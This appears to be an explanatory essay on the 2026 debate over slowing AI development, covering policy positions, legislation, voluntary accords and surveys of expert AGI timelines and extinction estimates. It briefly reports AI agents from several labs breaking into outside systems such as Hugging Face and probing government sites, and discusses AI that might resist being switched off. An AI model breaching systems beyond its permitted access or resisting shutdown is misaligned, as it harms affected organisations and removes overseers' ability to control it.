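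A month later, the Beijing company Moonshot AI released a model called Kimi K3. According to Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026), it beat leading models from Anthropic and OpenAI in blind tests of front-end coding (building the part of a website that users see). Sacks wrote that America was "tying itself in knots" with bans on data centres and a push for federal agencies to approve models before release, and added, "This is how you lose the AI race". Trump makes the same point more bluntly, saying "Whoever wins AI, wins", according to The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*.

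The warnings strengthen this argument, because if AI will soon be as powerful as Amodei says, it matters a great deal which country has it. A slowdown that bound only American companies could also move the most advanced work to places where American auditors and courts have no power. Moonshot planned to publish K3's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it.

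The lead is also short compared with the delays under discussion. Two of Amodei's 60- to 90-day waiting periods would take four to six months, or roughly half to all of the lead that Sacks describes. The loss would be smaller if Chinese developers progress partly by copying American ones, since they would slow down too.

K3 is weaker evidence against regulation than Sacks suggests. When Moonshot released it, American companies did not need approval for their models, because an order Trump signed in June made review voluntary. So a Chinese company nearly caught up with American companies that were free to go as fast as they liked. This suggests that the American lead is small, which is a fair reason to worry about future rules, but also that speed alone doesn't protect it. Axios adds that American regulators cannot directly control what a Chinese laboratory releases.

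Anyone who thinks every month counts should also care a lot about chips. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes criticism from both parties of how the Trump administration has policed chip sales to China, and a push to tighten export controls in the year-end defence bill. Sacks calls Trump's approach "pro-export". Supporters of exports hope to keep other countries dependent on American technology, but a rival can train its own models on the chips it buys.

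Supporters of a pause also argue that winning a race against China would gain nothing if neither country could control the system it built. Leo McKee-Reid, who runs an AI safety start-up, told Common Dreams that "existential risk affects us all" and that China is worried about it too. However, The Straits Times reports that China's government has so far rejected a slowdown. The government updated its AI safety framework on 14 September, but it is mainly worried about people using AI against its political system, ideology and infrastructure, and it does not intend the safeguards to hold Chinese companies back.

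### What delay would cost

On 14 September Trump telephoned Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, who was speaking on stage in Los Angeles, and Huang put him on speakerphone. ITPro's *Trump says AI concerns a "hoax" in on stage call* quotes the president saying that data centres "make people wealthy, and they make states wealthy" and that they are "the oil of the next 20, 25 years". In June, Sacks credited AI with much of the growth in American jobs in May, when employers added about 172,000. One month's total cannot show how many of those jobs existed because of AI.

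Others expect benefits far greater than jobs. *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology* (Lindsay, 2025) quotes Hassabis predicting that AGI will cure terrible diseases and give people much longer and healthier lives. If he is right, people whom AI could have saved will die during any delay.

If advanced AI would prevent a million deaths a year, delaying it by a year would lead to a million deaths. But if the delay also lowered the chance of human extinction by one in a thousand, it would save about eight million lives in expectation, counting only people alive today. The expected losses and gains are equal when the reduction is about one in eight thousand. So anyone who thinks a year's delay would make AI even slightly safer has a strong reason to accept it. An accelerationist could answer that the chance of extinction is practically zero, or that a delay would raise it by handing the lead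 to a less careful country. The second answer makes the argument from benefits depend on the argument about China.

How much harm a delay does also depends on what is delayed. Hospitals could keep adopting today's models, which Narayanan thinks are already good enough to transform the economy, while developers waited 60 or 90 days before starting on the next generation. The argument that delay does harm is much stronger against a strict limit on chips, because hospitals need chips too.

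### Are the feared scenarios too vague?

Sacks told Fox Business that AI had become "the new climate change", an imminent catastrophe that is supposed to require government intervention but has "very little evidence to support it". The comparison doesn't help his argument, because the evidence that people are warming the planet is very strong. He did say he was open to evidence of a real problem. Huang took a similar position at the Los Angeles event, where he approved of whistleblowing but objected to predictions about the future, which he called "not grounded in science" (Raj, 2026, *I'm telling you, it's a hoax*).

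Jon Lindsay, who studies security and technology at Georgia Tech, gives a more careful version of this objection. He is not an accelerationist, since he thinks the chance of AGI by 2041 is approximately zero. He examines a book that Henry Kissinger, the former secretary of state, wrote with Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, and others. According to the book, AI will be both a key determinant of world order and a destabilising force. Leaders will be unable to trust their best intelligence, yet machines will be able to kill people with little uncertainty.

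Lindsay compares this with the principle of explosion, a rule of logic which states that anything follows from a contradiction. Suppose a statement P is both true and false. Because P is true, "P or Q" is true for any statement Q. But P is also false, so Q must be true. Lindsay thinks writers on AGI can justify any policy they like in much the same way.

But the passages he quotes seem more vague than contradictory. A weapon can hit its target precisely while a general doubts the reports about the enemy's plans. Lindsay is right that a story that could end in order or chaos gives a government little guidance. Amodei's September warning is better in this respect. He gave six to twelve months for AI agents to become capable of taking over the internet, so by mid-September 2027 people should be able to tell whether models have come anywhere near that.

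Some smaller failures have already happened. ABC News reports that OpenAI, then Anthropic, then Meta disclosed that their models had got past other organisations' security, although people had switched off some safeguards in the OpenAI and Anthropic cases. Sacks himself described Anthropic's model Mythos as "at the level of a cyber weapon". These events are evidence of the kind he asked for, though they do not show that extinction is likely.

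Trump's prediction that whoever wins AI wins is at least as vague as the warnings. He doesn't say how anyone would know the race was over or exactly what the winner would get. Any objection to slowing down for safety because the warnings are vague therefore applies equally to hurrying to win.

### Leaving it to the companies

Sacks answered Amodei's essay the next day. He wrote that he would support the companies if they slowed down because their unreleased models scared them, but told them to "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission". According to The Straits Times, he said the call looked like regulatory capture, and that a company whose product enabled a damaging cyberattack would face enormous liability anyway. Asianet Newsable's *Former Trump Adviser Tells Anthropic CEO To 'Step Aside'* quotes him a day later as saying, "If you can't control it, then don't do it." He added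 that AI companies should not make the public fear that they cannot control what they are building, and that Amodei should explain how to make it safe or let somebody else lead Anthropic.

The concern about democracy is serious because nobody elected the heads of AI companies, and an executive who frightens voters about a technology that few outsiders can examine gains a lot of influence over the rules for it. Sacks's alternative is for courts to discipline companies after their products cause harm.

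Mark Zuckerberg argued against a slowdown in friendlier terms. He wrote that every lab has "the responsibility and incentive" to go at the pace that safety requires, ABC News reports in *Zuckerberg distances Meta from calls for a coordinated approach* (2026). Meta had delayed its own AI agent, Muse, for several months, and he wrote, "We didn't call for everyone else to do this before we would". According to Mathur's *Zuckerberg says AI labs can self-regulate, rejects industry slowdown calls* (2026), he also expects customers to reward safety, since people don't want an agent that ignores their instructions. Huang argued that safety is a matter for engineers more than lawyers. ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026) summarises his reasoning: people build AI systems, so they can control them. This doesn't follow, because people also build things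 that fail, such as bridges that collapse.

Customers' preferences protect customers but do much less for outsiders, such as a company whose systems somebody else's agents break into. Liability is meant to fill that gap, but nobody could sue after human extinction, and even after a smaller disaster a company can lose no more than it owns. If a company worth $1 trillion causes $5 trillion of damage, its owners bear at most a fifth of the loss, so they have too little reason to prevent it.

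Europe is about to try the approach that Sacks prefers. The European Union's strict product liability rules start on 9 December 2026 (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). Under strict liability, a victim has to show that a defective product caused the harm, but not that the maker was careless. However, the rules compensate individuals rather than companies, and they apply to products on the market. They would probably not have helped Hugging Face, a company that OpenAI's agents broke into during an internal test.

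Sacks has also mocked Amodei's plans as a "DMV for AI", after the state offices that license American drivers and are notorious for their queues. Fortune (2026) replied that plenty of industries thrive despite safety regulation. Aviation is one example. But a wait as long as a new medicine's clinical trials would ruin an AI company, so it matters a great deal whether approval would take weeks or years.

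Some critics thought the companies would never slow down by themselves. Bolt (2026) took this view in *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff*, on the conservative site Townhall. Anthropic then postponed its next training run in November without waiting for a law or for its rivals, as Sacks had told it to. The delay was only about six weeks, so it doesn't show that a company could hold back for a year while others went ahead.

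The alternative to alarming the public is that executives reassure people while their own staff expect a disaster. Huang himself called Coxon "courageous" for speaking out, according to Hindustan Times' *Nvidia CEO takes call from Trump on stage*. Much of what Coxon revealed was his colleagues' predictions, so it is hard to welcome his testimony and reject all predictions.

### A divided industry

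Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk backed Amodei's call within days, and Satya Nadella of Microsoft indicated that he agreed. Three of the four run direct competitors of Anthropic. They gave up little by agreeing, since a general slowdown would hold back their rivals too.

Huang has a financial interest in playing down the danger. Nvidia sells the chips that developers use to train models, and its shares fell 3.4% on 14 September as investors worried that AI companies might spend less. Readers have the same reason to discount his view that the danger is overblown as they do to discount an AI company's claim that AGI is close.

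Zuckerberg disagrees with Amodei less than the headlines suggested. He supports independent evaluators and wants more of them. He also says Meta has committed to using most of its computing power to serve people, and he has asked all labs to do the same. But he rejects coordination because he thinks each lab can act alone.

Wang's November call for the whole industry to change course was awkward for Meta, because Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, had implied in September that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary. Wang then played down the difference in a second post, quoted by TheWrap, saying he was proud of what he and Zuckerberg had done for safety, including delaying Muse. Will Fithian, a Berkeley statistician quoted by Common Dreams, pointed out that Wang had not said that Meta would slow down or that the government should intervene. Wang's call is good evidence that a senior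 person at Meta is worried, but not that Meta has changed its plans.

### What people asked for and what they got

By December 2026 no government had limited the pace of AI development, although the requests had produced several weaker measures.

| Request | What followed by December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Pause letter, March 2023: stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for six months | No general pause |
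| Statement on AI Risk, May 2023: make the risk of extinction a global priority | President Biden's executive order on AI in October 2023, which Trump revoked in January 2025 |
| Employees' letter, July 2026: US support for international tools to pace AI | A US-China channel for AI incidents and a dialogue, neither of which limits pace |
| Amodei's first step: evaluators inside companies | Commitments from Anthropic and OpenAI, with less access than employees have |
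| Amodei's second step: common safety standards and limits on pace in democracies | A White House accord on controls and audits, with no limit on pace |
| Amodei's third step: agreements with authoritarian countries | The same US-China channel and dialogue |

The timing in the table doesn't prove that the requests caused the measures. Biden's order, for instance, also came after the release of ChatGPT, which had made AI a political subject.

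On 14 September Trump told Huang that the whole thing was "a hoax", though he conceded in the same call that "we have to be a little bit careful". Surprisingly, on 29 September he and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Musk's SpaceX, which owns xAI) signed a White House accord on internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. An executive order accompanied the accord. Vice President JD Vance said that the administration preferred working with AI companies to regulating them, according to Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*.

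The accord is voluntary, though Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026) reports that the White House was considering making it binding. Officials and the companies met again on 3 December to set deadlines. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that each company agreed to form an internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December. The companies are to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, and they "will aim" to have an independent board committee review their compliance by then.

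Financial auditors also work for the companies they examine, but the law specifies what they must check and punishes companies that lie to them. Under the accord, a company could hire a lenient auditor or set itself easy standards without breaking any law, though it would risk embarrassment and perhaps a binding rule later.

Members of Congress have proposed many AI bills, but Congress has passed none of the main ones. In September, Senator John Kennedy was about to introduce a bill for a "kill switch", Senator Josh Hawley had a safety bill and Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to ban superintelligence. Senators said that none of the bills was moving (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*). Senator Rick Scott, quoted by ITPro, pointed out that Congress had not passed a budget and asked, "So you think we're going to get AI done?"

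Sanders' bill, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, goes furthest. It would ban artificial superintelligence, pause advanced AI development until the government had written safety regulations, and create a new department to oversee AI.

A separate House bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would let the Department of Homeland Security order companies to slow or shut down their most powerful systems, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). The bill covers a system if training it cost more than $100 million in computing and the company earned at least $500 million from offering it to others in the previous year. Companies would have to report incidents within 15 days, and a company that defied an emergency order could owe $20 million a day. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed the break-in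 at Hugging Face. But it excludes systems not yet offered to anyone and incidents during structured testing, so it would apparently not cover that break-in.

The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill on audits, transparency and incident reports, has led to a dispute over how far it should limit state laws. Its first version would have stopped states from adding new duties in these areas. In November one of its sponsors, Representative Lori Trahan, published an outline that would let states keep stricter laws, but she has not yet published the revised text.

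Democrats won both chambers in the November elections, and Lieu will join their House leadership in January. The law firm Crowell & Moring nevertheless calls the scope and timing of any new laws uncertain in *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Trump can veto a bill, and overriding him takes two thirds of each chamber. Even if every Democrat voted to override, about 30 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate would have to join them. Any bill that Congress hasn't passed when its term ends on 3 January will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Sanders still thinks Trump might come round. "He changes his mind every day", he told McQue in *Regulating AI will be a top priority for congressional Democrats* (2026).

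State laws are the main binding rules on frontier developers in the United States. California's law, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. New York's RAISE Act, which has similar aims, takes effect on 1 January 2027. In December 2025, Trump signed an executive order against state AI rules that called for companies to be "free to innovate without cumbersome regulation" (Fortune, 2026). But an executive order cannot repeal a state law, and Lieu's office argued that only Congress can override the states.

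At the United Nations in September, 22 countries led by Finland and Norway declared that AI must stay under human control. Secretary-General António Guterres called for "responsible pacing", and Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI. None of these statements requires companies to do anything. Aguirre (2026), in *Statement*, welcomed the calls on behalf of the Future of Life Institute but asked for licences, criminal liability for executives and a halt to recursive self-improvement.

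A few days later, after Trump met China's president Xi Jinping, the United States announced a regular dialogue and a channel for discussing AI incidents, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The next exchange was due by November. The channel could stop one government from mistaking an accident for an attack, which would be valuable even if neither country slowed down.

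### After a warning or after an accident

OpenAI twice paused some of its training in 2026, both times after its agents had reached outside systems. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) describes a two-week pause in August in part of the training of OpenAI's latest models. The Associated Press' *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (2026) reports that OpenAI announced a broader pause in September for its most capable models and said it would resume only when confident in additional safeguards.

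The table separates measures that followed an accident from those that followed a warning. Several followed both.

| Measure | What came before it | Legal force | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's training pauses | Accidents | Company decision | August pause over; September pause to last until OpenAI adds safeguards |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Accident | None unless it becomes law | In a House committee |
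| Embedded evaluators | Mainly warnings | Voluntary | Started, with limited access |
| Anthropic's delay | Mainly warnings | Company decision | Training postponed to January |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Both | None unless it becomes law | Introduced in September; Sanders plans more AI bills in 2027 |
| White House accord | Both | Voluntary | First deadline on 31 December |
| UN declaration by 22 countries | Both | Not binding | Adopted on 21 September |
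| US-China channel and dialogue | Both | No treaty | Announced on 25 September |
| FRONTIER Act | Draft from before the summer's accidents | None unless it becomes law | Revised outline, no new text |
| California and New York laws | Debates before 2026 | Binding | California's in force; New York's starts on 1 January |

Accidents seem to have made companies stop work faster than warnings did. The comparison is a little unfair, though, because OpenAI could pause its own training the same day, while the employees' letter asked for tools that several governments would have to build together. Accidents also make warnings more persuasive. The UN's scientific panel on AI cited the Hugging Face break-in when it said that safeguards were "unravelling".

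In June 2026 the American government banned two of Anthropic's models for a couple of weeks because it feared that users could get around their cybersecurity safeguards. This was the government's most forceful act, and it followed neither a known accident nor a warning about AGI. The Straits Times reports that officials had to use export control law because there was no law about AI safety. The administration that took these models off the market opposes requiring approval for new ones. The ban suggests that officials will act quickly on a specific, present danger, which is much easier to explain to a president than the danger of a superintelligence.

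### Does saying that AGI is near speed up the race?

Gary Marcus argues that the people who warn about AGI have undermined their own aim of slowing AI down. In his view, they gave AI companies free publicity and persuaded the White House that the technology was vital to the nation by saying that language models would soon change the world. Marcus also fears that nobody will listen when real AGI arrives, because people will remember the false alarms.

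He objects mainly to the word "soon". A warning that AGI would be dangerous, without the claim that it was close, would give investors and generals much less reason to hurry.

The best evidence for his view is the founding of OpenAI, if fear of AI was part of the reason for it. Some of the warnings also read like arguments for racing. Lindsay quotes the AI 2027 forecast, in which American officials believe they must keep building more capable AI or "catastrophically lose to China". Trump's talk of winners and losers is similar, as though he had accepted the forecasters' claims about AI's power and ignored their warnings about its danger. But there is no evidence that he got the idea from them, and he also compares data centres to oil, a comparison that doesn't require believing in AGI.

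Marcus' main example is a quarrel between Anthropic and Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary. According to Marcus, Amodei refused to let the military use Anthropic's AI for mass surveillance or for drones that operate without human control, and Hegseth turned to Altman instead. Marcus thinks Hegseth was so aggressive "perhaps in part because of the hype". He is right to hedge, since a defence secretary might want better surveillance and cheaper drones for reasons that have nothing to do with AGI.

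The investment in giant data centres is harder to explain. Lindsay calls it a "faith-based" strategy and cites a Morgan Stanley forecast that it will reach $3 trillion in America by 2029. If the equipment lasts ten years on average and investors want a return of 10% a year, the data centres would have to earn about $600 billion a year after running costs. By comparison, Anthropic's annual revenue was running at more than $65 billion by the end of July, according to a source quoted in Reuters' *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says* (2026).

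So investors must expect AI to earn far more than it does now. They do not need to expect AGI, because a technology as useful as electricity could also earn $600 billion a year. Already large revenue, fear of losing customers to a competitor and government encouragement would explain much of the building even if nobody had warned about superintelligence.

Optimists spread the same belief. Lindsay quotes Altman as writing that "the takeoff has started" and that humanity is close to building digital superintelligence. Investors can hear this from the head of OpenAI, so they hardly need to hear it from Yudkowsky. To show that the people who warn had a separate effect, Marcus would have to find investors or officials who were swayed by the warnings but not by the optimists' promises.

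Stock prices give him little support. American technology shares fell on the first trading day after Amodei's September essay. They should have risen if the essay had worked mainly as publicity. But Amodei had also called for a slowdown, which would reduce spending on chips, and one day's trading cannot measure the effect of years of forecasts.

Whether the warnings were a mistake also depends on when AGI arrives. Suppose they speed up the race by six months but get auditors into the laboratories. If AGI is two years away, the auditors may be worth the lost time. If it is twenty years away, as Marcus thinks it could be, there would have been plenty of time to get auditors in without the warnings.

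## What surveys of AI researchers and forecasters show

Experts disagree widely about when AGI will arrive. Marcus thinks it could take twenty years, but the AI Futures Project called its November 2026 forecast "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All", a title that *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) lists among its references. A survey can show how many people in the field share each view, though not which view is right.

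### What AI Impacts asked

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, and her colleagues collected answers to the latest one in December 2024 but did not publish them until September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), they emailed 19,874 addresses belonging to researchers who had published in 2023 at five leading AI conferences or in one leading journal. They received 2,052 responses (10%) and analysed 1,580 after removing people they had invited by mistake.

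Most headlines come from a question about the probability of AI causing "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". AI Impacts' *FAQ* explains that each respondent is randomly shown one of three versions. The general version has no time limit and does not specify how AI would cause this outcome. Another specifies people's inability to control advanced AI as the cause, and the third covers only the next 100 years. In 2023 the median answer was 5% or 10% for every version, so the wording made little difference.

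In the 2024 survey, the median answer to the general version was 10%. The mean was higher, at 18.3%, because some people gave very high figures. Across all three versions, 51% of the 1,489 respondents gave at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%.

Researchers' worry probably grew much less than the median for the general version, which doubled from 5% to 10% in a year. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) gives the 2023 mean as 16.2%, only about two points higher than the year before. People tend to answer such questions in round numbers, so the median can jump from 5% to 10% when a small share of respondents move from one to the other.

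AI Impacts also asked when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, assuming science continues without major disruption. The combined answers gave an even chance by 2042. The date was 2061 in the 2016 survey, and it moved most between 2022 and 2023, after ChatGPT came out. But *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reported a median of about 2040 to 2050 from an earlier survey of a different group of experts, so the expected date has not moved closer in every survey.

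When AI Impacts asked instead when every occupation could be fully automated, the even-chance date was 2098. This is hard to reconcile with the 2042 date for machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people. Such machines could do all of a plumber's tasks, and so could replace the plumber. Yet the dates are 56 years apart, and Grace and her colleagues don't know why. 2098 is about as justified as 2042 as the year researchers expect full automation. Both dates also depend on the analysts' judgement calls. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) explains that in the earlier rounds each respondent gave only three pairs of a year and a probability, and that the analysts then fitted a curve to each person's answers and combined the curves.

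The researchers disagreed about how fast AI should develop. When asked what global pace of AI development would make them most optimistic about the next five years, 34% chose a faster pace, 34% a slower one and 29% the current one. However, 72% wanted more research on AI safety. More of them were seriously concerned about AI spreading false information (83%) than about a powerful AI with badly chosen goals (46%).

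Portfolio also cites a survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers in which only 3% named existential risk as their main concern. This is consistent with the 10% median, because a person can believe a catastrophe has a one-in-ten chance of happening and still worry more about a harm they consider almost certain.

### What happened to the 10%

Alexander cited this survey in defence of the warnings and reported it accurately, including the full phrase about extinction or disempowerment. Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute told TVW that the median view was "something like a 10% chance that this technology kills us all". He had the median right but applied it to extinction alone, leaving out disempowerment.

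Nobody knows how much of the 10% is for extinction, because AI Impacts did not ask about it separately. Grace sees some evidence that extinction is a small part, since some respondents mentioned other disasters in their comments. Paul Christiano, whose "50/50 chance of doom" Alexander quotes, gave roughly that chance in a 2023 post to humanity irreversibly ruining its future, but at most about 20% to people dying out. If the survey's respondents divided their answers in the same proportion, a 10% answer would include at most about a 4% chance of extinction.

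Scher also added the condition "if we keep building it". AI Impacts set no such condition, so a respondent who expected governments to ban dangerous AI could give a low figure for that reason. The condition would probably have raised the answers. Scher's two changes therefore have opposite effects, and the survey can't show whether his figure is too high or too low.

Reports of the 2023 survey contained similar errors. IFLScience reported the median, 5%, as the mean, which was three times as high. The Washington Examiner's *AI ‘superintelligence’ would pose 5% or greater risk of extinction, researchers claim* presented the answer as being about superintelligence, which the question did not mention.

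By the autumn of 2026, several separate estimates of 10% were circulating. NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* reports one from the MIT AI Risk Initiative, which consulted more than 270 experts. International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026) quotes another from Geoffrey Hinton.

| Whose estimate | What has a 10% chance | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
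| Median researcher, AI Impacts | Extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | None |
| Experts, MIT AI Risk Initiative | More than a million deaths or over $100 billion in losses, without more safeguards | Five years |
| Hinton | AI kills all humans | Ten years |

The MIT group would count a cyberattack that cost $100 billion and killed nobody as a catastrophe, so a person could accept its estimate and still consider extinction impossible. Time limits also change. Hubinger put the chance of extinction at more than 10% "within the next decade", but a summary at the top of the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) reads "this decade", which has only about four years left.

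### What "median 2050" leaves out

The Forecasting Research Institute surveys a panel of AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers and economists every month. It puts the same questions to members of the public and to superforecasters, people with unusually good forecasting records. Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, it asked them when AGI would arrive. It defined AGI as a system on the market that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, for no more than five times the cost of human labour. A system that beat nearly all lawyers and programmers but failed at one other office job would not meet this demanding definition.

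The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports in a heading "a median forecast that it will occur by 2050", but that date is conditional. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. The experts then said when this would happen if it happened at all, and the median answer was 2050.

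The experts gave AGI a 50% chance of arriving by 2050, assuming it arrives before 2100. Given an 80% chance that it arrives before 2100, the overall chance by 2050 is about 40%. On the same assumption, the experts gave a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065, so the overall chances are about 20% and 60%. The overall chance reaches 50% when the conditional chance reaches 62.5%, which happens around 2057 or 2058 if the chance rises steadily between 2050 and 2065.

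These figures are approximate because each is the product of two medians. To get the true median, the institute would have to multiply each expert's two answers and then take the median of the products.

| Forecaster | Chance of AGI before 2100 | Chance by 2050, if before 2100 | Overall chance by 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 20% | 19% |
| B | 80% | 50% | 40% |
| C | 30% | 90% | 27% |
| Median | 80% | 50% | 27% |

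Multiplying the medians of the two answers gives 40%, but the middle forecaster's overall chance is only 27%. This happens because C doubts that AGI will come at all but expects it early if it does. On the real panel, the people who are surest that AGI will come probably also expect it soonest. If so, multiplying the medians gives nearly the right answer.

The question is also about whether the panel will agree that AGI exists, which could happen years after somebody builds it. In 2025, the institute misreported the forecasts for a similar question. The average expert predicted that 23% of the panel would say in 2030 that AI had progressed rapidly, but the institute at first reported this as a 23% chance of rapid progress. It later corrected its report, but Wladawsky-Berger (2025), a technology blogger, gives 23% as the probability of rapid progress.

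A definition that is easier to meet makes AGI seem much closer. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) describes a poll of 103 researchers by the news site Cybernews in October 2026. Cybernews defined AGI as a system that performs a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. By this definition, 22.3% said that AGI already existed, and another 24.3% expected it within two years. Even if the sample were random, the margin of error on the first figure would be about eight percentage points.

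Nearly 40% of these researchers wanted to slow development of the most advanced systems. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports that more than half favoured slowing or stopping it, apparently in the same poll. Both figures are higher than the 34% who preferred a slower pace in the AI Impacts survey, but the questions and samples differ too much for the comparison to show that opinion shifted.

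### How the forecasts have done so far

Some of the shorter-term forecasts have already been tested. In the spring survey, the median expert predicted that by the end of 2026 the best AI model would complete software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours, with an 80% success rate. METR reported on 8 May that a model from Anthropic had reached 3.1 hours, while the survey was still open and more than seven months of the year remained.

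In 2025 the panel also estimated the chance that by 2040 AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven famous problems in mathematics. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, reports that a quarter of the experts put this at 81% and another quarter at 30%. The Riemann Hypothesis is one of the seven, and if Levent Alpoge's proof of it holds up, the event happened about a year after the forecast. A 30% chance spread evenly over fifteen years is about 2% a year, so the sceptical quarter should have been very surprised.

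These cases suggest that experts have recently underestimated progress in mathematics and software. They are weaker evidence that AGI will arrive sooner than experts expect, because the institute's definition requires success in every office occupation, including those where a computer can't check the work.

The panel has raised its expectations a little. The share of experts who thought AI would most likely be a "technology of the century", comparable to electricity, by 2040 grew from 38% in the summer of 2025 to 53% in the spring of 2026. Narayanan and Kapoor expect something close to this outcome. But on average the experts gave it a 35% chance, and gave another 35% to something greater, comparable to agriculture or even to the rise of humans.

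### Why experts disagree

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) investigated the reasons for these differences. ("P(doom)" is slang for a person's estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe.) He emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, and 111 took part. He asked them how well they knew various AI safety ideas and whether they agreed with nine statements about AI.

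Field found two clusters of beliefs among experts. Some see AI as a controllable tool, and tend to think that future systems will have no goals of their own, that people can always switch them off, and that the risks are exaggerated. Others expect AI to become an agent that tries to preserve itself and is hard to control. The clusters overlap. Of all respondents, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that such risks are overstated. If the same people answered both questions, at least a fifth agreed with both.

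He thinks many sceptics are simply unfamiliar with the arguments. For example, 63% of respondents had never heard of "instrumental convergence", Bostrom's argument about why an AI would avoid being switched off, or knew only the name. Of those who knew about methods for supervising AI systems more capable than people, 15% thought people could always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the others.

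The evidence for this explanation is thin. People who already worry about AI are more likely to read about AI safety, which would produce the same pattern. The sample included only about ten safety researchers, most of them from a fellowship on AI safety. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking the risks overstated was −0.23, so familiarity with the concept accounts for only about 5% of the variation in that opinion.

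Field also had each participant read one of four randomly chosen texts. Three were warnings about technology, and the other was an ordinary news article about AI. Opinions barely changed, whichever text they read. One short text can't teach people much, but if ignorance were the main cause of scepticism, a clear statement of the argument should have had some effect. The much larger AI Impacts survey of 2023 also suggests that ignorance isn't the main cause, since people who had thought little about smarter-than-human machines gave the same median, 5%, as everybody else.

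Field's observation that experts have different kinds of future AI in mind is more convincing. Two researchers may agree about every existing model but disagree about whether future models will be tools or agents, and a survey of their knowledge would not settle that disagreement.

### Who answered and who counts as an expert

About nine in ten of the researchers AI Impacts contacted for its latest survey did not take part. If worried researchers were more likely to respond, the results exaggerate how common the worry is. In the survey, 51% of respondents put the risk at 10% or more. If such researchers were twice as likely to respond as the rest, their true share would be about 34%. If they were five times as likely, it would still be about 17%.

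A bias that large in who responded is unlikely. AI Impacts paid people to take part, and its 2023 invitation described the topic as the future of AI progress without mentioning risk. About 95% of those who answered any question reached the end, so few can have quit over the questions about extinction. Some researchers do stay away because of their opinions. In 2024, two of the twelve who gave a reason for refusing said, among other things, that they disliked how others might use the results.

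The risk of a skewed sample is much greater when people know the topic and choose to come. At the Harvard event described in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, the audience answered a question adapted from the AI Impacts survey before the speakers began. Their median answer was around 50%, ten times the researchers' median in 2023, though the organisers had also changed the wording slightly and asked more than two years later. Even among 59 leaders and thinkers in the existential-risk community, the median was lower, at 25% in February 2026.

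AI Impacts surveyed few of the people who build the most advanced models, because their companies now publish less at the conferences where it found its sample. Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous AI behaviour, has published interviews with twelve current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put the chance of extinction at 10% or more, a figure he called absurdly high. But Palisade found its interviewees through personal contacts, so their answers cannot be assumed to be typical of employees at these companies.

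Critics of the survey also doubt that people who build AI have any special knowledge of how it will affect humanity. A researcher who designs neural networks may know little about how governments would respond to an AI that escaped control. The Forecasting Research Institute's mix of experts is less open to this objection. Its superforecasters, whom it chose for their forecasting record rather than their knowledge of AI, gave the same 80% chance of AGI before 2100 as the experts and a median date of 2047. This agreement is mildly reassuring, though the two groups may have read the same reports.

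### Is a 10% chance of extinction evidence of anything?

Hinton told the BBC that "nobody knows how to estimate" the chance that AI will kill everyone, and then called 10% "not an unreasonable estimate". He may have meant only that he could not rule out 10%, which would not contradict his first remark.

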